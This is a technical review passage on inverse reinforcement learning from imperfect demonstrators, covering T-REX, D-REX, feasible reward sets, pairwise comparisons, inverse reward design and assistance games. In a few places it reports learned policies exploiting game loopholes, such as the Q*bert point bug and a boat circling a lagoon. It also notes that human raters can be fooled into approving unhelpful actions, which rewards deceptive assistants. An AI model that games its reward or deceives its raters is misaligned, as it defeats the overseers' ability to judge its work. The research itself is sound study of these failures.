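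In one set of three trips, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the naive and sophisticated routes. People gave the highest ratings to explanations that the agent was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Their agreement with the program makes its assumptions more plausible but doesn't prove them, since people might share the same mistaken assumptions about each other.

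Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that IRL generally can't identify the best policy for agents who discount non-exponentially, even when the form of discounting is known. Their example is someone who discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1, and is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits afterwards 30. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. At the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

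An observer who assumed that she discounts exponentially and makes no mistakes would have to conclude that she likes paying for memberships. Even if the observer understood her discounting, they would still have to decide whether her best policy is the one she preferred before joining or the one she preferred at the gym.

### Options the demonstrator never had

An observer can also be wrong about what the demonstrator could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

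They simulated such mistakes in four grids with a goal worth 2 and patches of lava. A person demonstrated the best route among those open to her, and the robot assumed she had chosen from a different set. Regret here is how much less return the robot earned than one that knew her real options, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

| Robot's mistake | Was the best route open to the person? | Average regret |
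|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The regrets in the first two rows cancel exactly, because swapping the robot's set of options with the person's turns one mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero whenever each mistake is as likely as the same mistake with the two sets swapped, and the person would have made the same choice from either set.

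The average in the last row is larger than the value of the goal because the person's choice, the best of her own poor options, may be the worst of the options the robot considers. For example, if she could only take long routes through lava, and the robot compares her route with shorter and safer ones, it infers that she wants to spend as long as possible in lava.

Wrong assumptions about what the demonstrator knows or notices have similar effects. In examples from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an algorithm that assumes she knew infers that she wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting her passwords appears to enjoy resetting them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* studies simulated drivers with limited attention and, for comparison, fits a standard IRL model that assumes full attention. The standard model can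 add a bonus for driving over ice, so a driver who failed to notice the ice could look like one who enjoys driving on it.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, because this makes the most damaging kind of mistake less likely. This default seems reasonable when the person has probably seen the best option. But the robot watching the shopper had already assumed too many options, and to correct this, it would need to find out what she had noticed on the shelf.

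## Learning from demonstrators known to be imperfect

An observer who distrusts every model of a demonstrator's mistakes can use other information about her. A coach may know which of her attempts went best, that she is improving, or that she never falls far short of the best possible result. Like a chess player's rating, these facts provide information about the true reward that the recordings don't contain.

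### Explaining a ranking

Most IRL algorithms look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so clumsy demonstrations lead to a reward that recommends clumsiness. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, look for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their algorithm, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), takes recordings in order from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and R(τ) is the sum of these rewards along a trajectory τ. The model of the ranking is

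P(τ_j beats τ_i) = exp(R(τ_j)) / [exp(R(τ_i)) + exp(R(τ_j))]

and training adjusts the network to minimise

L = −Σ log P(τ_j beats τ_i), summed over all pairs in which τ_j ranks higher

Suppose the courier tries each of her three options once, and someone ranks the near job first, the far job second and going home last. This ranking excludes every constant reward. It also excludes rewards of 10, 0 and 9, which lead to the same optimal behaviour as 10, 9.9 and 0. The ranking doesn't give the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so the loss function sets them by convention. L is 0.64 for rewards of 10, 9.9 and 0 but only 0.01 for 10, 5 and 0, so T-REX would favour the latter rewards, much as Ng and Russell's program favoured a large margin.

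Fitting the reward is a classification problem, with no inner loop and no need to know the transitions or even the demonstrator's actions. T-REX solves a forward problem only once, at the end. It still contains a behavioural model, but of the person who does the ranking, whom the formula for P treats as Boltzmann-rational.

Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on video frames. Brown and colleagues therefore compare thousands of short excerpts and assume that an excerpt from a better recording is better, which is often false. In most of their games, the excerpt from the better recording must also start no earlier than the other. This encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses, which is sensible for games but is an assumption the designers added.

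In the main tests, the demonstrators were programs that had only partly learned their tasks, and their demonstrations were ranked by true return. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the best of the worst nine demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX reached 46.9, while a program trained on the true reward reached 199. The demonstrator was still crawling, and the T-REX policy learned to crawl faster. With better demonstrations, the best of which covered 89.9, T-REX reached 143.4. In these robot tasks, T-REX also received the simulator's penalty for wasted effort, so it didn't have to infer the whole reward.

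### When the extrapolation goes wrong

A ranking doesn't show which difference between two attempts made one better. Suppose the courier's round takes 60, 50 and 40 minutes on three days, and the faster days rank higher. A reward for speed fits this ranking, and a 30-minute round would score higher still. If she also carried fewer parcels on the faster days, a reward for carrying fewer parcels fits equally well, and carrying none would score highest.

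Similarly, T-REX learned to prefer long, close games in Pong, a table tennis game. It still beat the best demonstration, which had lost badly. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the learned reward correlated only weakly with the true one, and T-REX covered a distance of 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration. T-REX scored zero in Hero, where the player must get through a maze, blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies.

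Brown and colleagues also tried recordings of human novices, ranked by their true scores. T-REX far outscored the best novice in three games, for example by 6,869 to 875 in Q*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge, another maze game, it scored 0 while the best novice scored 2,600, and it also scored below the best novice in Ms Pacman. The results in the maze games suggest that ranking whole attempts is least informative when an attempt can go well in some parts of a task and badly in others.

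T-REX can tolerate some mistakes in the rankings. In a hopping task, it did so with about 15 percent of the pairs in the wrong order. The researchers then showed videos of the Atari demonstrations to paid online workers, collected six labels for each pair, and used the majority label. The majority labels matched the true scores for 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

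### Labelled failures

A label of "success" or "failure" is a ranking with two levels. Most of what happens in a failed attempt is fine. A driver who crashes, for example, has usually stayed on the road and obeyed the traffic lights until then. A learner that simply matched the successes and avoided everything in the failures would therefore be avoiding good behavior too.

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) extended maximum entropy IRL to learn from both successful and failed demonstrations. As Brown and colleagues describe it, their method finds a policy that matches the average feature totals of the successful demonstrations but not those of the failed ones. There is then little reason to avoid a feature that is equally common in both, such as staying on the road, but more reason to avoid one that is more common in failures, such as following too closely. The method requires the reward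 to be a weighted sum of known features, and someone must label each demonstration as a success or failure.

An earlier method by Grollman and Billard (2011) learned only from failed attempts, but a person had to sort them into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short, which came close to giving the machine the goal's location.

### Making a ranking out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, remove the human judge. Their algorithm, D-REX, works as follows:

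1. Clone the demonstrator's policy from unranked recordings.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level q, it takes a random action with probability q and follows the cloned policy otherwise.
3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Give this ranking to T-REX.

The ranking is right, on average, if the clone is clearly better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as the noise increases. Performance fell almost steadily on all nine tasks tested. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a paper on learning from demonstrators of mixed ability, warns that this pattern may not hold in more complex domains.

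The assumption that the demonstrator beats a random policy is weaker than near-optimality, and it rules out the sign-flipped reward. A courier who reliably picked the worse job would do worse than a coin toss, so D-REX doesn't need to consider her. The assumption doesn't rule out a consistent mistake, though. Suppose a courier handles parcels carefully but always takes the near job out of habit, when the far one is slightly better. Noise makes her drop parcels and take the far job more often. The runs with less noise are better overall, so the assumption holds, but D-REX is likely to reward both the careful handling and the habit because both are more common in those runs.

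The table gives game scores for both algorithms. T-REX and D-REX learned from different demonstrations, so each result should be compared with the best demonstration for the same algorithm. D-REX was not tested on Hero.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
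| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 930 | 1,123 |

Each algorithm's figure is the best average from three training runs, which makes methods with variable results look better than they are. Picking the best run also requires access to the true score.

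The enormous Q*bert scores, like the score of the boat that circled in a lagoon, don't show that the programs learned what players are trying to do. T-REX's reward predicted the true score poorly in that game, but the program scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let η be the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and let m be the largest difference between the learned policy and the optimal one in the discounted total of any feature. If ε is the demonstrator's suboptimality, the learner does better whenever

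ε > m + 2η / (1 − γ)

At a discount of 0.9, an error of 0.05 per state in the learned reward means that the guarantee holds only if the demonstrator falls short of the optimal return by more than 1. Most guarantees in IRL instead require the demonstrator to be good enough. But a very bad demonstrator will usually also make the reward harder to learn, and nobody can check the shortfall or the reward error without the true reward.

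### Watching someone learn

Suppose the courier took the near job on 30 percent of days last month and on 40 percent this month. An observer who pooled the two months would conclude that she prefers the far job. But if she is learning the work, the increase suggests that she prefers the near one.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, turn this idea into a formula. They assume that the learner moves from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ by a "soft policy improvement":

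π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q^π₁(s, a))

Here Q^π₁(s, a) is the soft value of taking action a and then carrying on with the old policy. She therefore improves each choice on the assumption that her later choices will be as clumsy as before. Taking logarithms and substituting into the soft Bellman equation for the old policy gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) [ log π₂(a | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) D(s′) ]

where D(s′) is the KL divergence between her old and new policies in the next state. This R differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. If she has stopped learning, D is zero, and what remains is the reward that merely restates the policy.

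For example, suppose the near job is worth 10, the far site offers a choice of two jobs worth 12 and 4, and β is 1. A beginner picks between options with equal probability everywhere. To her, the far site is worth the average of its jobs, 8, plus 0.69 for the entropy of her own choice. At a discount of 0.9, the far route is worth 7.82. After one improvement, she takes the near job 89.8 percent of the time.

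The far route is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 to someone who picks the right job at the far site, but an observer who mistook her for an expert would conclude that the near job is better. The formula corrects this mistake by adding a term to the far route for the change in her choices at the far site. Her new log-odds favour the near job by 2.18, and the term adds 2.98 to the far route, which leaves the far route ahead by the true difference of 0.8.

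Exact recovery requires both complete policies, the transitions, γ and β. In a small grid where the observer had all of these, the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72, and a policy trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, the maximum. With only 1,000 recorded steps from each policy and the wrong β, the observer still outscored learners that used three other ways of improving, but did slightly worse than one that used Q-learning, a standard algorithm.

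Jacq and colleagues then ran tests on simulated robots, scaling the scores so that the learner's first observed policy got 0 and its last got 1. The observer scored 1.54, 1.40 and 1.53 on three tasks. On the hopping robot it scored −0.99, which is worse than the learner's first observed policy. They suggest this may be because the robot fell early on and spent so much time on the ground that the observer inferred that lying there was rewarding.

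Real learners sometimes get worse for a while. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that each change goes in the direction that would increase the return fastest, even if the step is so large that performance falls. If θ is the list of numbers that define the policy, w the weights of the reward and α the size of the step, then

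θ_new − θ_old = α G w

where G describes how a small change in each entry of θ would alter the discounted total of each feature. The observer estimates θ and G from recordings. The equation is linear in w, so ordinary least squares over several steps gives the reward's weights.

Suppose θ is the log-odds that the courier takes the near job. When her probability of taking it rises from 30 to 40 percent, θ rises by 0.44. The gradient of her return at 30 percent is 0.3 × 0.7 × (x − 0.9y). If α is 1, the rise in θ equals this gradient, so x − 0.9y is 2.1. If α is unknown, the observer learns only that the near job is better, and needs to see other choices to find the ratios between rewards.

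In tests on a grid, Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered a good reward from four types of learner, including three that don't follow the gradient explicitly. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner. It failed again on the hopping robot, where Ramponi and colleagues' method succeeded. But Ramponi and colleagues described the reward with only two features, the distance moved and the size of the action, which gave their method a considerable advantage over networks that had to learn the relevant features.

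T-REX can also learn from a demonstrator who is still improving, by ranking later attempts above earlier ones. On most of the robot tasks, this worked about as well as ranking the attempts by true return.

All these methods assume that the change is an improvement. Two courier firms could record the same drift towards the near job, one from a trainee who is getting better and the other from a tired employee who is getting worse. The methods would infer the same reward from both recordings, and its sign would be wrong for the second firm.

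### Adding weaker experts to an optimal one

Suppose a racing company's professional driver is optimal. Her laps still don't reveal the size of the penalty ζ(s, a) for each action she avoids. A weaker driver who takes those actions, and is still nearly as good, shows that the penalties can't be large. Poiani and colleagues prove that each such driver adds the constraint

expected discounted total of ζ along the weaker driver's runs ≤ ξ, from every starting state

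where ξ is the bound on her loss. This is linear in ζ, so the feasible reward set remains easy to describe.

Knowing how much an imperfect demonstrator loses can rule out many more rewards. Suppose the near job is worth x and the far job 0.9y, with x and y each between 0 and 1. An optimal courier who takes the near job shows that x ≥ 0.9y, which leaves 55 percent of rewards feasible. If a trainee always takes the far job and is known to lose at most 0.1 by it, then x − 0.9y must also be at most 0.1, and only 10 percent of the original rewards remain. A trainee who copied the courier exactly would have ruled out no further rewards, however tight the bound on her loss.

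### Removing the optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues need no optimal demonstrator. For each demonstrator k they take an occupancy measure d_k and a bound ε_k, and keep every reward R for which some function V of the states satisfies

V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a

(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) − Σ d_k(s, a) R(s, a) ≤ ε_k for every k

The first line forces V to be at least as large as the optimal values, so the first sum in the second line is an upper limit on the best possible return. The second line keeps each demonstrator's return within ε_k of that limit. Both lines are linear in R and V, so a linear program can search the whole set.

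Adding a demonstrator removes from this set only the rewards under which she would perform worse than her bound allows, and it removes all of them. If the bounds are correct, the true reward always remains in the set.

Whether the set shrinks to the right rewards is harder to establish. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the largest suboptimality that the truly optimal policy has under any reward still in the set. Their first theorem limits this error to

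‖d − d⋆‖₁ + ε

where d⋆ is the optimal policy's occupancy measure, and d and ε are averages over the demonstrators, with whatever weights make the sum smallest. If the average demonstrator spends 5 percent of her time differently from the optimal policy and the average bound is 0.05, the error is at most 0.15. But an average bound can't be small unless at least one demonstrator's bound is. The theorem therefore does without a perfect demonstrator, but it is only informative if somebody is close to optimal.

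The second theorem replaces closeness with coverage. Take any wrong reward R̃, under which the optimal policy would lose more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reward R′ that does make the optimal policy optimal, with two properties. Going from R′ to R̃ must raise the return of the optimal policy by more than it raises k's, and k's loss under R′ must be within δ of her bound. Her loss under R̃ is then

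(more than δ) + (more than 0) + (at least ε_k − δ)

which is more than ε_k, so her constraint excludes R̃. If this works for every such R̃, the error is at most δ.

The demonstrators don't have to be good, but the bounds on their losses have to be tight. A courier who loses 0.4 a day is useful to the observer if her bound is 0.41, but may be useless if it is 0.8. To use the theorem, the observer therefore needs to know fairly exactly how bad each demonstrator is.

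### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals that each carried an agent to another square. In one series, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew how to use a different portal and ignored the rest. The researchers measured error as the optimal policy's suboptimality under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

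| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows matter most because no demonstrator in that series was any good. Maximum entropy IRL fitted their pooled behaviour, in which almost everyone ignored any given portal, while the feasible-set method learned something from each demonstrator. Every demonstrator had the same bound of 0.1, even in the first series, where their skill varied widely, so in this test the method didn't depend on rating each one accurately.

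A weakness of this error measure is that a constant reward would score a perfect zero. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators' average return from that of a much worse baseline policy. This is sensible and resembles D-REX's assumption that demonstrators beat random behaviour, but a low error in the table doesn't show how informative the chosen reward is.

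The language-model test is less open to this objection. The task was to solve arithmetic questions by writing a chain of calls to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. Kim and colleagues trained a scoring model based on the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and counted how often it scored the correct chain above one with a single wrong tool.

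On average across one to five demonstrators, the feasible-set method chose the correct chain 70.2 percent of the time and the maximum entropy method 32.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. With all five demonstrators, the feasible-set method reached 75.2 percent. This is a real gain, since each demonstrator could do only a fifth of the task, but the method still chose the wrong chain a quarter of the time on a task with an exact right answer.

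### How a majority can outvote an expert

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum entropy and ranking methods can still have a large error on data for which the paper's first theorem guarantees almost none. The maximum entropy example has one state and two actions. One demonstrator nearly always takes the better action, and many others always take the worse one. The algorithm gives each demonstrator a value of β in advance, based on that demonstrator's bound.

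If the good demonstrator has a β of 5 and the bad ones have a β of 0.1, each bad demonstrator still counts slightly in favour of the action she takes. When the two actions' rewards are non-negative and sum to one, 95 bad demonstrators are enough to make the algorithm value the worse action at least 0.5 above the better one. The feasible-set method avoids this because it treats a loose bound as no evidence.

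The example for ranking methods is less damaging. It has a good demonstrator, two middling ones and a bad one, and the ranking compares each of the first three only with the bad one. The algorithm gives all the reward to the middling demonstrators' favourite action. Also comparing the good demonstrator with each middling one would correct the answer. Both results show that bad data sets exist, but neither shows that they are common.

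An algorithm could also estimate each demonstrator's skill. Kim and colleagues cite Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) for a method that infers one shared reward and each demonstrator's expertise, so that more reliable people have more influence. This can work because the reward is the same for everyone. If two couriers have the same reward, and one takes the near job with log-odds of 1 and the other with log-odds of 0.25, the first has four times the β of the second.

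Such a model can measure how well each person's behaviour fits the reward that best explains the group. Suppose nine couriers take the near job on 73.1 percent of days because they share a false belief about the far site, and a tenth, who knows better, takes it on 26.9 percent. If the observer fits a separate non-negative β to each courier, the most likely reward favours the near job, and the tenth courier gets a β of zero, so the model treats the only expert in the group as choosing at random. Estimating β also wouldn't stop the 95 bad demonstrators from outweighing the good one, because the bad ones agree with one another perfectly.

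### Where the extra information comes from

The main T-REX experiments ranked demonstrations by the true reward, which an observer doesn't have. The rankings by online workers are a better guide to practice. The workers judged the videos by a short written description of each game's goal. Somebody had therefore stated the objective in words, and the workers and the network together turned it into a reward for each video frame. This is much easier than writing such a reward by hand, but workers can't recognise a better attempt at something the description leaves out or the video doesn't show.

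Bounding a demonstrator's suboptimality requires more information than ranking demonstrators does. To say that a trainee driver loses at most 0.1, a coach has to add up everything the trainee does worse, in units of the reward. If the reward is lap time, the coach can measure the loss with a stopwatch, but then IRL is unnecessary. If the reward also includes tyre wear and crash risk, the coach needs to know how these trade off against time, which is what the company wanted to learn. A rough bound is easier to give and may still exclude many rewards, though it may not satisfy the coverage theorem.

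The assumption that a demonstrator is learning is a mild one, and over months of practice it will often be true. But people improve at whatever their feedback measures. A courier whose app pays her per parcel will get faster at delivering parcels, and an observer who infers her reward function from that improvement may learn more about the app's payment scheme than about what she wants from the job.

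## Comparisons, proxy rewards and questions as evidence

People can provide evidence about a reward without doing the task well, or at all. Someone who has never delivered a parcel can watch two couriers and say who did better. A manager can write a rough scoring rule for deliveries, and a courier who knows that a machine is learning from her can deliberately make her goals clear. An observer can use this evidence without a near-optimal demonstrator, but needs to know how well these people judge, write scoring rules or teach.

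### Comparing two attempts

T-REX's formula for rankings is the standard model of a comparison, and comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If G(τ) is the discounted total reward along a trajectory τ, the formula makes the log-odds of a judge's choice proportional to the difference in reward:

log [P(τ₁ beats τ₂) / P(τ₂ beats τ₁)] = β [G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)]

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that someone comparing two trajectories sees both, while a demonstrator implicitly chooses among all the trajectories she could have produced. This helps explain why judging can be easier than demonstrating, which requires finding a good trajectory and carrying it out. The observer of a demonstration also has to guess which other trajectories were open to the demonstrator. But a single comparison usually reveals less than a demonstration. When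 they let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to ask for, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

With enough data, comparisons can reveal more about a reward than any policy does. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between pieces of trajectories, with a known β, determine the reward of every step that can occur. An optimal policy does not determine the size of any penalty, and even a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and redistribution. Comparisons remove this ambiguity because a piece can be a single step, in which case the judge compares immediate rewards instead of long-run values.

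For example, the courier's choices at two discount factors gave βy = 5 and β(x − w) = 5.5, where w is the reward for the walk, and her choices at other discount factors could not separate x from w. If β is 1 and she prefers the walk to no walk in 62.2 percent of comparisons, then w is 0.5 and x is 6. An observer could also ask her to compare finding a customer at home with finding the customer out. Her answers would show whether she values the trip at 10 either way, or at 20 if the customer is home and 0 if not.

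This works only if she judges each piece on its own. If she gives the walk credit for the job at the end of it, the observer will count the job twice.

It also works only if she makes mistakes. A judge who never errs would rank outcomes worth 10, 9.9 and 0 exactly as she would rank outcomes worth 10, 1 and 0. Suppose a machine must choose between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two. The toss is worth 5, so the machine should take the middle outcome under the first reward and the toss under the second. The observer could tell the two rewards apart by asking her to compare gambles. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

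The judge's competence now matters just as the demonstrator's did. If she picks each of two attempts half the time, she may value them equally or be unable to tell them apart. An observer who estimated β from easier comparisons would conclude in either case that the attempts were equally good.

The judge can also be consistently wrong. Suppose one delivery round is worth 1 more than another, but the courier on the worse round hides a damaged parcel, which makes that round look better than the other by 1. With β = 1, the judge picks the worse round 73.1 percent of the time, and the observer infers a difference of the right size but the wrong sign. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who rate AI assistants can be fooled into approving of unhelpful actions, which encourages deceptive behaviour. This will probably get worse as machines become more capable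 than their judges, because the judges will be more likely to miss a well-hidden flaw.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues show that comparisons, demonstrations and several other kinds of evidence fit a single behavioural model. A person chooses an option c from a set C, and a "grounding function" ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of her choice is

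P(c | R) = exp(β E[R(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β E[R(ψ(c′))]), summed over all options c′ in C

where R(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for.

| Evidence | The person's options | Behaviour that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two attempts | The attempt itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Stopping there or carrying on |
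| Instruction | Every instruction she might have given | A random trajectory that obeys it |
| Written reward | Every reward she might have written | What the robot does in training with that reward |

An untouched carpet also fits the model, because if there is a shorter route across it and nobody has left a footprint, a robot can infer that the residents want people to walk around it. The observer can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities if the errors are independent, but they may not be. For example, a person who underestimates how dangerous a road is will probably make the same mistake when she drives on it and when she judges other drivers.

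The model applies to so many situations because it assumes approximate optimality in all of them. Jeon and colleagues derive it by supposing that a person's choice is worth ε less than her best option on average, and is otherwise as random as possible. A larger ε gives a smaller β. For example, if β = 1 and there are two options whose values differ by 1, ε is 0.269. Choosing β therefore requires the observer to say how suboptimal the person is, which he can't work out from her choices without knowing the reward. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a robot could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

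### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a proxy reward, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes as an approximation to a true reward too complex to write down exactly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a robot should treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers are likely to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, usually the training environment.

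The true reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights w. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average feature totals that the robot collects in the training environment when it follows them. The probability that she would write this proxy is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

and by Bayes' rule the robot's belief about the true weights becomes

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

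Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she might have written. To compute it exactly, the robot would have to solve a forward problem for each proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. In one, the robot runs maximum entropy IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃, so a higher β for the designer means more assumed demonstrations.

In the experiments, a robot had to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map had only dirt, grass and the target, but 5 percent of the test map was lava, which the designer had forgotten. No trajectory in training could touch lava, so φ̃ is the same whatever weight the designer gives lava. Reading the proxy therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about that weight.

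Uncertainty alone will not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that crossing a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10 or 10, and that a shortcut across one square saves 2. The shortcut is worth 2 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible rewards and plan for the worst of them. The worst case for the shortcut is −8, so the robot goes round. They acknowledge that this caution would also make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

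In the harder tests, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square, none of which stood for lava. It entered lava on fewer runs than a robot that took the proxy literally. Both did worse when the proxy relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The researchers chose the proxy themselves in these tests and drew it at random in the simpler ones, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula allows for.

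The boat that circled in a lagoon shows how the assumption can fail, because the lagoon was part of the game in which the program trained. A robot that applied inverse reward design to that game would infer that its designers wanted boats to go in circles. It could reach the right answer only by using the races the designers had imagined, in which hitting targets went together with finishing.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires the designer to approximately solve the problem of choosing a good reward for the training environment. Other researchers try to make this easier. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy reward for each environment, and each proxy only has to work in its own environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes new environments, and the designer revises her proxy to suit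 them. Both methods should expose mistakes such as the missing lava, but only if the designer can recognise bad behaviour.

### Teaching and asking

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this as a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it is. Both therefore do better if the robot learns what she wants, which gives her a reason to help it learn.

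In one of their examples, the person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expected expert behaviour would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she made one of each instead, she would lose 0.02, but the same robot would make 50 of each, worth 50.

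IRL's usual assumption therefore gives the person a reason to violate it. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), while an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The robot also has a reason to ask questions. If it has to act before she makes anything, its best choice is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it knew θ, it could get 67.8 on average. It should therefore ask her for θ if she can answer accurately and asking reduces that value by less than 17.8.

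Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated teachers in a grid with several high-reward areas, using 500 random reward functions. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teacher also visited other good areas. The robot ran maximum entropy IRL in both cases and earned more reward after watching the teacher. It learned best when it expected a moderate number of mistakes in the demonstrations, because many different reward functions lead to the same perfect behaviour.

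### Mistaking a demonstrator for a teacher

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens if the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. Suppose the person walks on a pavement beside some grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, someone who only wants to get home is equally likely to take either route, but a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. A "literal" robot, which assumes she isn't teaching, lowers its probability that the grass is allowed from a half to a third. A "pragmatic" robot, which assumes she is, lowers it to zero.

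"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" proves that, in any game where a person and a robot share a payoff, a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. This is because the literal robot is the best partner for someone who isn't teaching, and a teacher by definition does at least as well with that robot as a non-teacher does.

Milli and Dragan then used recordings of 60 people moving through grids with coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. The researchers who had collected the recordings told some participants that a learner would watch them. The literal robot inferred which colours were safe more accurately than the pragmatic robot when people weren't teaching. It was also slightly more accurate when they were, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 70 percent of the teachers fitted the teaching model better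 than the literal one, which partly explains the pragmatic robot's poor performance.

Milli and Dragan prove that a model of people can predict their behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about their rewards. For example, some actions make sense under only one reward. Predicting the frequency of those actions more accurately improves the model's predictions but not the inference, because the actions already identify the reward. The inference depends on how well the model predicts ambiguous actions, and it may predict those less accurately.

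Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot. In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to a partly built shape. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. If the person wants A, she puts her block at the side. If she wants B and isn't teaching, she is equally likely to put it in either place. A literal robot that starts with probability b for A therefore raises it to

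2b / (1 + b)

after seeing a block at the side. If b is 0.2, the result is only a third, so the robot puts its own block on top and builds B. No action available to her would make it build A, however rational it believes her to be.

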